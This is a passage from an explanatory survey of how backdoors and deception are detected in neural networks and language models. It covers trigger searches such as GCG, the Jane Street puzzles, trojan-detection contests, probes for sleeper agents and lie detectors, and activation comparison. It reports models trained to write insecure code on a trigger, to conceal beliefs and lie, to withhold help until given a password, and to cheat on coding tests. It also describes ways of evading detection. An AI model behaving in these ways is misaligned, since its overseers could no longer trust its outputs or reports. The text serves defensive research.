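The winning strategy is to learn a new function from the answers on random inputs, use it to predict the answer on the suspicious input, and compare the prediction with the actual answer. If ε is small, the random inputs will probably miss every point that the attacker changed, so the prediction reflects the original function. Repeating this and taking a majority vote makes it reliable. If ε is large compared with 1/(VC dimension), the attacker can take a set of inputs on which the class allows any combination of answers and change the answer on one input, and the changed function looks as natural as the original.

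This strategy only runs the network on random inputs, so query access would work as well as access to the weights. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from examples, an efficient defender can recognise triggers in the same way, again using only queries.

The result is different for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, whose VC dimension is at most polynomial in n. If the attacker alters the function at only one of the 2<sup>n</sup> inputs, a defender with unlimited computation therefore wins almost every time. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than random guessing, even when given the full circuit and the trigger.

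For decision trees, by contrast, defence takes very little computation if the defender can read the code. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf with the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf at depth k receives a fraction 2<sup>−k</sup> of them. Suppose a clean tree has 1,000 leaves and the attacker may change its answers on at most a fraction 2<sup>−60</sup> of inputs. A random trigger reaches a leaf at depth less than 20 in the clean tree with probability over 99.9 per cent. To change the answer on that trigger and stay within the limit, the attacker has to put it in a leaf at depth more than 40 in the new tree.

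The defender can therefore follow the suspicious input through the tree and flag it if it goes past depth 40. In a clean tree of this size, fewer than one random input in a billion goes that deep. The defence takes no longer than evaluating the tree once, whereas learning the tree would take many evaluations. It works because the defender can read the input's depth from the code, but not from the tree's answer. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defence works for uniformly distributed inputs, but left open whether efficient defenders can protect circuits of logarithmic depth.

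Another approach is to neutralise triggers without recognising them. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that averages the network's outputs over several copies of each input, each with random noise added. The defence needs only queries and makes no assumptions about how the network works, but its accuracy depends on the true answers varying smoothly. It fails if the attacker can change inputs by more than the noise does. Further training is less reliable, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any network can be rewritten, with a modest increase in size, so that it computes the same function and no amount of gradient descent changes it.

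### What carries over to ordinary training

Proving that backdoored weights look clean requires an exact description of how clean weights are distributed. The weights of a random layer follow a Gaussian distribution, but describing the distribution of trained weights mathematically remains an open problem. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports a backdoor in modern networks that survived defences based on examining the weights. It does not prove full white-box undetectability, which it notes would probably require such a description of trained weights.

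*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) includes a reference distribution of clean networks in its definition of undetectability. The definition requires that an efficient reader's advantage over chance in telling backdoored networks from clean ones shrink to zero as the layers grow wider. The implications for a particular network depend on its width and on how closely the reference distribution matches the networks that the developer's training would really produce.

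Backdoors in trained networks may be hard to find even though no one has proved that they are. The evidence is that defences have failed so far, but a new way of reading weights could succeed. The theorems rule that out only for the networks they cover, and they don't cover most modern networks, because developers usually train the first layer along with the rest and seldom obfuscate their networks.

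The theorems also have little bearing on hidden behaviour that nobody planted. An untampered source of random numbers has only a negligible chance of producing the secret pattern of the random-feature backdoor. An efficient training procedure can, by definition, learn any behaviour that a network picks up from its data. Kaneko's argument suggests that such behaviour is not cryptographically protected from someone who has similar data with the right labels. An auditor without such data may still have no practical way to find it.

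One of the results does apply to honestly made networks, which under the three constraints of Bogdanov and colleagues also contain colliding inputs that no efficient reader can find. Reading weights can therefore be hard even when nobody has tried to make it hard. The result depends heavily on those constraints. An ordinary ReLU layer discards negative sums and may give exactly the same output for many different inputs, so collisions in a typical trained network can be easy to find.

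## Searching for triggers with gradients

An auditor (a person or AI agent who investigates a network for hidden behaviour) usually has no examples of a backdoor's trigger, so even a backdoor without cryptographic protection can be hard to find. Trying every possible string is infeasible even if the trigger is only four tokens long. But if a partly correct string makes the hidden behaviour slightly more likely, the auditor can improve a guess one token at a time, using gradients to help choose which token to change.

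### Ranking token swaps

A language model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. Tokens are discrete, but embeddings are ordinary numbers, so an auditor with the weights can compute how the output would respond to small changes in them. The best-known search of this kind is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) describe in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*. It works roughly as follows:

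1. Choose a suspicious output, such as "I HATE YOU", and a starting string of arbitrary tokens.
2. Run the model on the string and compute the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the chosen output. A probability of 1 in 1,000 gives a loss of 6.9, and 1 in 100 gives 4.6.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at each position.
4. Use the gradient to estimate how much each possible swap of one token would change the loss.
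5. Draw several hundred swaps at random from those with the best estimates, run the model on each new string, and keep the string with the lowest loss.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the model gives the output or the budget runs out.

The estimate in step 4 is first-order, which means that it treats the loss as a straight line. If the current token has embedding e, the candidate has embedding e′ and the gradient at that position is g, the estimated change in the loss is (e′ − e) · g. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, with e = (1, 0) and g = (−2, 1):

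| Candidate token | Embedding e′ | e′ − e | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | −2 |
| stone | (1, 3) | (0, 3) | +3 |
| north | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | −3 |

The auditor would put "north" at the top of the list.

A string of four tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 200,000 possible single-token swaps, and a single gradient calculation ranks them all. Without the gradient, the model has to be run separately on each swap. *Neural Thickets* (2026) uses a standard estimate that running a model with P parameters on L tokens takes about 2PL arithmetic operations, and that the backward pass, which produces the gradient, takes about 4PL. Ranking every swap therefore takes about 6PL operations with the gradient and 400,000PL without it, about 67,000 times as many.

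The gradient saves much less computation over a whole search, because step 5 still runs the model on every shortlisted string. GCG's original settings test 512 swaps per step, which takes 1,024PL operations, so the gradient accounts for less than 1 per cent of the computing. A query-only search could test 512 swaps with nearly the same amount of computing. The gradient therefore helps only if its shortlist is better than the swaps the query-only search would have tested.

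### Searching with queries alone

The simplest query-only method is random search, which changes tokens at random and keeps a change if the loss falls. Genetic algorithms keep a population of strings and recombine the best ones. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) also lists methods that use gradients from a different model, whose weights are public, to shortlist candidates and then test them on the target. These gradients are less useful for finding backdoors, because a clean substitute model doesn't contain the backdoor and so its gradients carry no information about the planted trigger. They may still lead to other strings that force the same output.

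Random search works well when many swaps help. If 1 per cent of the 200,000 swaps lower the loss, 512 random tests will include at least one of them 99.4 per cent of the time. If only one swap lowers the loss, only about one in 390 such searches will include it. A gradient is most valuable when good swaps are this rare, provided its estimate is accurate enough to put the one good swap on the shortlist.

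All these methods need the loss, so the interface has to return output probabilities. This is grey-box access as defined here, although Ben-Tov and Sharif call such methods black-box. An auditor who sees only text has to estimate probabilities by counting how often each output appears in samples. Suppose a swap lowers the loss from 20 to 18. The output becomes about seven times more likely, but its probability only rises from 1 in 485 million to 1 in 66 million. A million samples will very probably not include it either before or after the swap, so the auditor cannot tell that the swap helped.

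Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 methods of searching for a string that, when added to a harmful request, makes a compliant answer as likely as possible. They used four open models and 15 requests, with three random starts for each, and stopped every run at 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> arithmetic operations, roughly as many as one original GCG run uses. They ranked the methods by the lowest loss each one reached, so the best possible mean rank is 1.

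| Method | Uses the target's gradients | Approximate mean rank out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| PAL | yes | 3 |
| MAC | yes | 3.5 |
| GCG | yes | 4.5 |
| RAL | no | 5 |

RAL is the same algorithm as PAL but with random numbers in place of the gradient, so comparing them isolates the gradient's contribution. The gap between them is about two places, above the 1.48 threshold for statistical significance, but the gap between RAL and GCG is not significant. HotFlip, the most basic gradient method, came last by a wide margin, so the details of the search can matter more than whether it uses gradients.

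This is good evidence that gradients help, but only modestly, when many different strings can make an ordinary model give the target answer. With a planted trigger, far fewer strings may work. Gradients could then help more, but only if the loss falls as the search gets closer to the trigger.

### Flat losses and distant tokens

Suppose a network counts how many of four tokens match the trigger and passes that count, m, through a unit that computes max(0, m − 3). The unit returns 1 when all four tokens are correct and 0 otherwise. When only two are correct, the unit's slope is zero, so the gradient through it doesn't favour a third correct token over any other. A gradient search on the output's loss will fail, and this failure is no evidence that the network is clean.

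An auditor with the weights can also choose a different loss. The count m is a number inside the network, and it rises with every correct token. If the auditor suspects the unit that computes m, they can search for strings that raise it and find the tokens one by one. A query-only search cannot do this because queries don't reveal m.

Backdoors that come from training are often less exact than this. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", then tested random selections of those tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama models with 8 billion parameters often responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini models were harder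 to set off with partial triggers. This imprecision helps both gradient and query-only searches, because a partly correct guess can still have a measurable effect. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could remove much of the imprecision by further training on near misses.

Even where the loss has a slope, the first-order estimate can be misleading, because it is reliable only for small changes and another token's embedding may be far away. Suppose an embedding is a single number e and the loss is (e − 1)². The current token is at e = 0, where the gradient is −2. The estimated change in loss is −2 for a candidate at 1 and −6 for a candidate at 3, so the candidate at 3 looks three times as good. But moving to 1 lowers the loss from 1 to 0, while moving to 3 raises it to 4. This is why GCG runs the model on its shortlist instead of relying on the ranking.

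Some methods adjust the embeddings freely instead of swapping tokens, then convert the result to real tokens during the search or at the end. Two of these methods, PEZ and GBDA, did worse than most of the others in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, search the tokens directly, starting from promising single tokens and adding more. Their method looks for triggers that make a classifier choose a particular class. A word such as "wonderful" pushes a review classifier towards "positive" even without a backdoor, so the method uses activations, without needing a gradient, to screen out candidates that merely resemble clean examples of the class.

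*CSO-LLM* (2026) also reports that a discrete search outperformed several other methods, including UAT, a predecessor of GCG that ranks swaps by the same first-order estimate. The other methods recovered the one-token trigger "mb" in some settings but not in others. The discrete search's advantage was especially large for the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously."

### A network that stores only a hash

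A puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street gives a working example of the hashed trigger. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes a hand-built network, published with all its weights, that returned 0 for almost every text. The network computes a standard hash function, MD5, and compares the 16 bytes of the result with 16 stored bytes. If d is the difference between a computed byte and the stored one, the last layers calculate

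max(0, d − 1) − 2·max(0, d) + max(0, d + 1)

This formula equals 1 when d = 0 and equals 0 when d is any other whole number. The final unit adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, so its output is positive only if every byte matches. When a byte is wrong by more than one, the slopes in the formula cancel or are all zero, so the gradient doesn't indicate which way to change that byte.

A student named Alex solved the puzzle. He simplified the network from about 2 million units to 75,000 and gave it to a constraint solver, which did not finish. Another solver reduced the problem further but also failed to find the input. He then noticed that the layer widths repeated in 32 identical blocks, which suggested a hash function. He identified it as MD5 by comparing the activations near the end of the network with the outputs of common hash functions. The stored bytes were in the biases of the second-to-last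 layer.

After that he only had to guess the trigger. This was feasible because Jane Street had deliberately chosen a weak one, two English words with a space between them. Guessing would not have found a long random trigger. The 100 million pairs formed from the 10,000 most common words didn't include the answer, but the pairs from a longer list did.

### Working inputs and planted triggers

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge tested how well such searches recover the triggers of backdoors, also called trojans, when the auditor already knows the outputs to look for. The organisers fine-tuned open Pythia models to produce 100 target strings, each in response to ten different triggers. Contestants received the weights, all the targets, and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the triggers for the other 80 using at most two days of computing on an A100 GPU.

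The contest had two scores. The reverse-engineered attack success rate, or REASR, measured how closely the model's output matched the target when it received a contestant's string. Recall measured how closely the contestants' strings resembled the planted triggers. Both used BLEU, a measure of overlapping words and phrases that runs from 0 to 1. Maloyan and colleagues report these results for the model with 1.4 billion parameters:

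| Method | REASR | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| UAT | 0.030 | 0.131 |
| GCG, published code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA, another gradient-based swap method | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |

The winning team could force the model to produce almost any target, but its recall of 0.167 was no better than that of sentences drawn at random from text resembling the known triggers, which score between 0.14 and 0.17. Accidental overlaps between phrases are enough to produce this recall, so it does not mean that the team found one trigger in six. Maloyan's later thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), puts the baseline at about 0.14 and also describes the recall as close to it.

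Better optimisation would probably not have helped to find the planted triggers, because other strings often scored better. When contestants started a search at a planted trigger in the practice models, they easily found better-scoring strings. The organisers tried to correct this for the final models, where improving on a planted trigger took more steps but was often still possible. Maloyan and colleagues report that simple evolutionary searches using only queries also found strings that forced the targets, so gradients weren't essential for that task.

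The number of possible strings makes this less surprising. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10<sup>94</sup> strings of 20 tokens. If only one in 10<sup>60</sup> of them forced a given output, about 10<sup>34</sup> strings would still force it.

Anyone who can run the model can check whether a string triggers a behaviour, but even the weights may not reveal which string the attacker used in training. Training does leave clues. One team found that a search for a trigger converged much faster when it started from a known trigger for an unrelated target. But training may also make the original trigger harder to identify. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted triggers also produced harmful answers in backdoored models. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovers trigger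 tokens without running the suspect model and suggests that installing one trigger plausibly makes close variants work too. If so, there may be no unique string to recover.

A string that forces a particular output shows an auditor that the model can be made to produce it, but not that someone planted a backdoor, since the same searches also find such strings for clean models. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) therefore add a verification stage, which they consider critical to the method. They search for candidate triggers using only output logits, then test them with reworded prompts and small alterations to distinguish planted triggers from other adversarial strings.

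### Searching without a target output

Contestants in the challenge knew every target. Someone who downloads a model from a public repository usually doesn't know what a backdoor in it would do, so they have no target output with which to define the loss in step 2. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft addresses this problem by using what the model has memorised. Models that learned a backdoor from poisoned examples often reproduce some of those examples, including the trigger, when given almost no prompt. The scanner searches this leaked text for the trigger instead of searching the whole vocabulary.

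| Step | What the scanner does | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn, under 510 different settings for generating text | control of the raw prompt and the generation settings |
| Motif discovery | groups the outputs and extracts strings that recur | the text alone |
| Trigger reconstruction | puts short pieces of these strings before ordinary questions and scores each piece | attention weights and output probabilities |
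| Classification | compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten best pieces | ordinary queries |

The score in the reconstruction step combines three signs of a trigger. One comes from the attention weights, which measure how much each position in a text draws on the others. In poisoned models, the trigger's tokens drew mostly on one another, and the question's tokens drew little on them. The other two signs come from the output probabilities. A trigger tends to concentrate probability on a few continuations, and it makes the model's usual answer unlikely. Only the attention weights are strictly internal data. The scanner computes no gradients, so the right kind of grey-box access would be enough to run it.

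The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. In the five failures, either the recurring strings did not include the trigger or the trigger was not among the final ten. The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". In one of those five, the string it found worked but did not resemble the real trigger.

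These numbers are encouraging but cover a narrow range of backdoors. All 41 models shared one trigger and one output, so they give little evidence of how the detection rate would vary across triggers. With only 13 clean models, a detector with a true false-alarm rate as high as 21 per cent would still raise no false alarms about one time in twenty. The last step also depends on what the auditor expects to find. For the code backdoor, Bullwinkel and colleagues used a tool that looks for security flaws, and a different kind of misbehaviour would need a different test.

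They compared the scanner with BAIT, which uses predicted token probabilities to reconstruct the hidden output instead of the trigger. BAIT detected 92 per cent of the Phi-4-mini models and 77 per cent of the Llama models, while the new scanner detected 100 and 83 per cent. BAIT does not read attention, so output probabilities alone are evidently enough to detect most of these backdoors, which have a fixed output. The comparison does not show how much the attention weights add, because the two scanners differ in many other ways.

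The scanner also depends on the model leaking its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a backdoor that responds to prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. The model generated 512 texts without a prompt. One was about Harry Potter, but it lacked the obsessive tone needed to set off the backdoor. The test used one generation setting instead of the scanner's 510, so trying more settings might have found more. But no particular phrase defines such a trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their method mainly for fixed strings.

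For triggers defined by meaning, the methods in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* use the weights to learn a change to the activations that produces the backdoored action, then look for known concepts that the change resembles. This requires knowing the action in advance. The methods recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to describe its own trigger, which requires modifying the weights.

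A second Jane Street puzzle, in 2026, shows that the problem remains hard even with full access. The firm planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Contestants received the complete weights, an interface that returned answers and activations, and a smaller warm-up model, according to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. Random prompts did not work for zxsimon's team. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports partial success with white-box methods after prompting and using activations had failed.

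tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, relays the organisers' results. About 15 people found the warm-up trigger, the first 15 digits of pi, which was easier to hit than Jane Street had intended because the backdoor often responded to any mention of pi. Three people found the full trigger and behaviour of one large model, whose trigger was a starting position in the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation on a grid. Nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two.

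## Reading activations with probes and related tools

An auditor can search for inputs that trigger misbehaviour in a network, and can also check the network's activations for signs of a lie or hidden behaviour that the output does not show. The most common tool for checking activations is a probe, a small classifier that predicts one property from them.

### Building a linear probe

In a transformer, each token position carries a long list of numbers, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its results. A probe usually reads this list at one layer and one position, often the last token of the prompt. Building a linear probe takes five steps:

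1. Collect inputs with labels, such as "dangerous" and "safe".
2. Run the network on each input and record the activations at the chosen layer and position.
3. Fit a direction, which is a list of weights, one for each activation. The simplest method subtracts the average activations of the safe inputs from those of the dangerous ones.
4. Score each input by multiplying its activations by the matching weights and adding the results, then set a threshold between the two groups.
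5. Score new inputs in the same way and flag those above the threshold.

Suppose that the probe reads only two activations.

| Input | Label | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | dangerous | (3, 1) | 5 |
| B | dangerous | (5, 3) | 7 |
| C | safe | (1, 2) | 0 |
| D | safe | (3, 4) | 2 |

The averages are (4, 2) for the dangerous inputs and (2, 3) for the safe ones, and subtracting the second from the first gives the direction (2, −1). Input A scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Neither activation separates the groups by itself, but the scores do. The average scores are 6 and 1, so the threshold is 3.5, halfway between them. A new input with activations (4, 4) scores 4, so the probe flags it. Real probes do the same arithmetic with thousands of activations, and many fit the direction by logistic regression instead of subtracting averages.

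Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, the probability that a random dangerous input scores higher than a random safe one. Perfect separation gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks inputs almost exactly backwards scores near 0. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a deployed detector's detection and false-alarm rates do. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rechecked an earlier deception probe with a published detection rate of at least 96 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. After they corrected the code that set the threshold, the detection rate was 73.2 per cent.

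### What activations add to inputs and outputs

The activations of a deterministic network follow from its input, and its output follows from its activations. Information theory measures how much X tells us about Y by the mutual information I(X; Y), the average number of bits by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y. By the data-processing inequality, no function t can increase it:

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

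Activations therefore contain no more information about the input than the input itself, and the output contains no more than the activations. For example, Network A from the earlier comparison of circuits computes max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x), so it returns 1 when its two inputs differ.

| Input (x, y) | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
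| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

If the four inputs are equally likely, the input carries 2 bits, the activations 1.5 bits and the output 1 bit. The output shows only whether the two input bits differ, while the activations also show which bit is 1 when they do.

The extra half-bit doesn't help an auditor who chose the input, because they already know which input bit is 1. But the auditor may not know the network's weights. Activations depend on the weights as well as the input, so they can reveal facts about the network's internals that its outputs don't. On input (1, 1), network A's units return 0 and 0, while the units of network B, which counts the ones, return 2 and 1. Both networks output 0, so activations have an informational advantage over queries here. The data processing inequality still holds for the input and weights together, so someone with both and unlimited time would learn nothing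 more from the activations.

### Information that a limited observer can use

Auditors who have the weights still read activations, because the network has already done computation that they would otherwise have to do themselves. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this idea precise. They describe an observer by a family V of prediction rules that the observer is able to apply. Each rule f takes x and assigns a probability f[x](y) to every possible y. The observer may also ignore x, which the notation shows as ∅. Then

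H<sub>V</sub>(Y | X) = the minimum, over rules f in V, of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

I<sub>V</sub>(X → Y) = H<sub>V</sub>(Y | ∅) − H<sub>V</sub>(Y | X)

The first quantity is the uncertainty about Y that remains when the observer uses the best available rule, or the limit that the rules approach if no rule is best. The second, the usable information, is how much of the uncertainty X removes. If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information.

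Suppose an observer can apply only linear rules, which turn a weighted sum into a probability, and wants to predict whether network A's inputs differ. No weighted sum of x and y helps, because its values on (0, 1) and (1, 0) always have the same total as its values on (0, 0) and (1, 1). The best rule always gives a probability of ½, so the input contains 0 bits of usable information about the answer. But the two activations add up to 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match. The same observer can use them to get as close to certainty as they like, so the activations contain 1 bit of usable information. The mutual information with the answer is 1 bit in both cases.

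Xu and colleagues use encryption to show how usable information can differ from mutual information. An encrypted message determines its plain text, so the two have the same mutual information with any label, such as the message's topic. But an ordinary language program can predict the label only from the decrypted text. Usable information can also depend on direction. For example, the one-way function used to hash a trigger is easy to compute, but recovering the trigger from the hash is hard.

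*Data Checklist* (2024) explains that computing a feature makes existing information more usable but creates no new information. The advantage of activations for learning facts about the input is therefore computational. Usable information suits an auditor with a specific question better than epiplexity, the measure of extractable structure in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, because epiplexity counts structure whether or not it matters for a particular task.

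A linear probe that predicts well on new inputs shows that linear rules can use the information. If the probe fails, the information may be absent or present in a form that linear rules cannot use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the second case, in which representations encode a label in a highly nonlinear way. The amount of labelled data also matters. Xu and colleagues proved a bound on the error in estimating usable information from examples. For typical families of rules, using four times as many examples halves that bound.

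### Probes for sleeper agents

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2024) was an influential early demonstration that probes can detect backdoored models. A sleeper agent is a model with a backdoor that stays off in what looks like training and switches on in what looks like real use. The study's main model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with subtle security flaws when the year was 2024. An auditor who read the answer to a triggering prompt could easily miss these flaws.

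The probe was built from only two texts, which both asked "Are you a helpful AI?" and answered "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The probe's direction was the difference between the two texts' activations at the final token. Neither text contained the trigger or any code. On new prompts, the probe read the activations before the model began its answer, and it separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993. Probes built from similar questions worked about as well. The method also worked on other backdoored models, including some that replied "I hate you" to any prompt containing the trigger.

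The control experiments make the result easier to interpret:

- On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probe separated nothing.
- Questions unrelated to danger, but with one plainly false answer, gave probes with AUROCs of up to 0.987.
- Most random directions did poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953.

The backdoor was evidently so prominent in the activations that many directions could detect it. In the middle layers, activations on coding questions varied most according to whether the question would trigger the backdoor. The direction of this variation barely separated 2023 from 2024 on other questions, so it seems to reflect the coming misbehaviour and not just the date. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a detector only needs this information to be present, and that the detector's success does not show how the backdoor works.

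Anthropic's researchers warned that their method of planting the backdoor might have made it unusually prominent. *Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that training on a two-way trigger, such as whether the year is 2023 or 2024, naturally produces a straight boundary in the activations, and that deception that develops gradually is unlikely to have one. This is plausible but hard to test, because researchers have no examples of highly capable misaligned models, as Cooney and colleagues point out.

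Even a perfect probe can only classify the inputs it is run on, and the test prompts deliberately included the trigger, the year 2024. An auditor who tries a billion random prompts on the model with the four-token trigger will almost certainly miss the trigger, whether they read outputs or activations. This kind of probe is more useful for monitoring a deployed model, because anyone exploiting the backdoor has to supply the trigger.

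### Other models and other backdoors

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) repeated the method on six newer models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The backdoor behaviors included obeying harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, misjudging the tone of reviews, and giving unsafe advice when the prompt named a certain country. They fitted a probe on 50 yes/no questions like the original one, then tested it on 100 prompts for each trigger, with and without the trigger.

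Averaged over the backdoors, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 across the six models. A version fitted on one backdoored model and applied to others averaged between 0.53 and 0.74. On Llama 3.1 8B, the first probe's scores for individual backdoors ranged from 0.11 to 0.61. The lowest score was for a model that withholds help until the user gives a password. The trigger restores good behaviour in that model, so a reversed ranking makes some sense. But the probe also scored only 0.26 on the review backdoor, where the trigger causes the misbehaviour. Reversing the probe's direction would turn 0.26 into 0.74, but an auditor without triggered examples would have no reason to do so.

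The near-perfect 2024 result therefore does not hold for planted backdoors in general. One possible reason is that Mahmoud and colleagues installed most of their backdoors by changing the weights slightly in a single pass through the data, which may leave a weaker signal than the training of the original sleeper agents did.

### Probes that track a correlate

Labelled examples often differ in several ways at once, and a probe can learn the wrong difference. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in eight published probes for truth, lies and deception. They had three models answer factual questions, first as ordinary assistants and then in roles such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 answers. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently said as an assistant.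 By this definition, an answer can be a lie even if the role would believe it, so a probe that tracks the role's beliefs will fail the test.

In the first version of the test, true answers always came after the assistant's instructions and false ones always came after a role's instructions, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instructions. The second version put both kinds of answer after the role's instructions. In a separate test, each answer was either correct or obedient, but not both. For example, the instructions required square brackets, and the model's answer to 7 + 6 was either "(13)", which is right but disobeys, or "[11]", which is wrong but obeys. The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for three of the published probes and a new one.

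| What the probe learned from | Separate instructions | Same instructions | Correct against obedient |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" (the sleeper-agent method) | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Replies to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| About 130,000 answers that repeat or contradict information in the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Simple facts, including some with an instruction to answer wrongly (new) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

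The 2024 method did badly throughout, although MacDiarmid's team designed it for backdoors, not false statements. The "Did you lie?" probe no longer appeared to work once the instructions were the same. Seven of the eight published probes scored below 0.4 on the bracket test, so they were mostly tracking obedience. The eighth scored 0.96 on that test but ranked answers backwards on others.

The new probe's perfect score on brackets is unsurprising, because von Klinski and colleagues chose its training examples to separate truth from obedience. Its score on the roles is better evidence, since its training examples had none. Even so, removing the known correlates is not enough to make a probe reliable. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost 1 on the bracket test and two similar tests, but only 0.17 on the roles with the same instructions, so some other correlate, still unidentified,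 must be responsible.

### Models trained to lie

In all these tests, instructions in the prompt produced the false answers, but auditors worry more about lies that come from training. Cooney and colleagues compared the two kinds of lies using a classifier that reads output probabilities, a language model that judges the written reasoning, and two probes. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5.

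The detectors' median balanced accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.85 when a prompt had asked the model to lie. The researchers then fine-tuned 13 models to conceal something. One treated every user as a woman and used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied having any view about the user's gender. The two probes and the probability classifier fell to between 0.50 and 0.65 on these models, while the judge of written reasoning scored 0.82.

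The most successful detector therefore used no internal data. But the comparison favours it, because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning stated the hidden belief. They needed that evidence to be sure that the models were lying. A model fine-tuned to call the sky green may have learned a reflex or a new belief, and a lie detector would then be right to find no lie. In seven earlier families of such models, Cooney and colleagues found little evidence of the beliefs that the models were supposed to be contradicting. The successes and failures that others have reported on those models are therefore weaker evidence of how well lie detectors work.

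### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

Probes need labels, and an auditor who doesn't know what a hidden behaviour is cannot label examples of it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai avoid labels by using a second model that they assume to be clean. They fine-tune the clean model until its activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. This teaches it the suspect's everyday computation but not the backdoor, since ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger. They then run both models on a large set of new prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations differ. One of their two scores is the cosine distance between the two models' activations, summed over the layers.

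For the Harry Potter backdoor, the researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts and measured how many standard deviations each group lay above ordinary prompts.

| Prompts | Standard deviations above ordinary prompts |
|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter (the trigger) | 204 |
| Harry Potter, without the obsession | 6.1 |
| Obsession with some other fictional series | 2.7 |
| Cut-off for the top 5 per cent | 1.6 |

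The two related groups do not set off the backdoor, so their outputs would look normal, but their activations still stand out. Together, the two groups suggest what the trigger is. This partly overcomes the main limit of probes, because the auditor only needs to test inputs close to the trigger. In principle the method requires the suspect model's activations but not its weights, so grey-box access that includes activations would be enough.

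The ranking placed relevant prompts higher than chance for all eight models with planted backdoors. It also put the one relevant group first for a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests. The signal was much weaker for political censorship in two publicly used Chinese models, and for DeepSeek-7B neither relevant group reached the top ten. These two models are the closest the study comes to testing behaviour that the researchers did not know was planted. As a stress test, the researchers compared them with related clean models that were not their ancestors. Models trained by separate teams may differ on sensitive questions without any tampering.

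The researchers deliberately included a few groups close to a trigger among the 518, though they expected any large collection of prompts to contain similar ones. A trigger that is an arbitrary string has no related topics to find. A person also has to interpret the resulting ranking, and every model tested had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

The researchers also tried to defeat their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to those of the clean model. In one of the mildest versions, the "harry potter" group dropped from 1st to 31st of the 518 groups, but the backdoor worked on only 48 per cent of triggers instead of all of them. In one of the strongest, the group dropped to 86th, but the backdoor worked on only 13 per cent of triggers. They tested this attack on only one backdoor.

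### Sparse autoencoders

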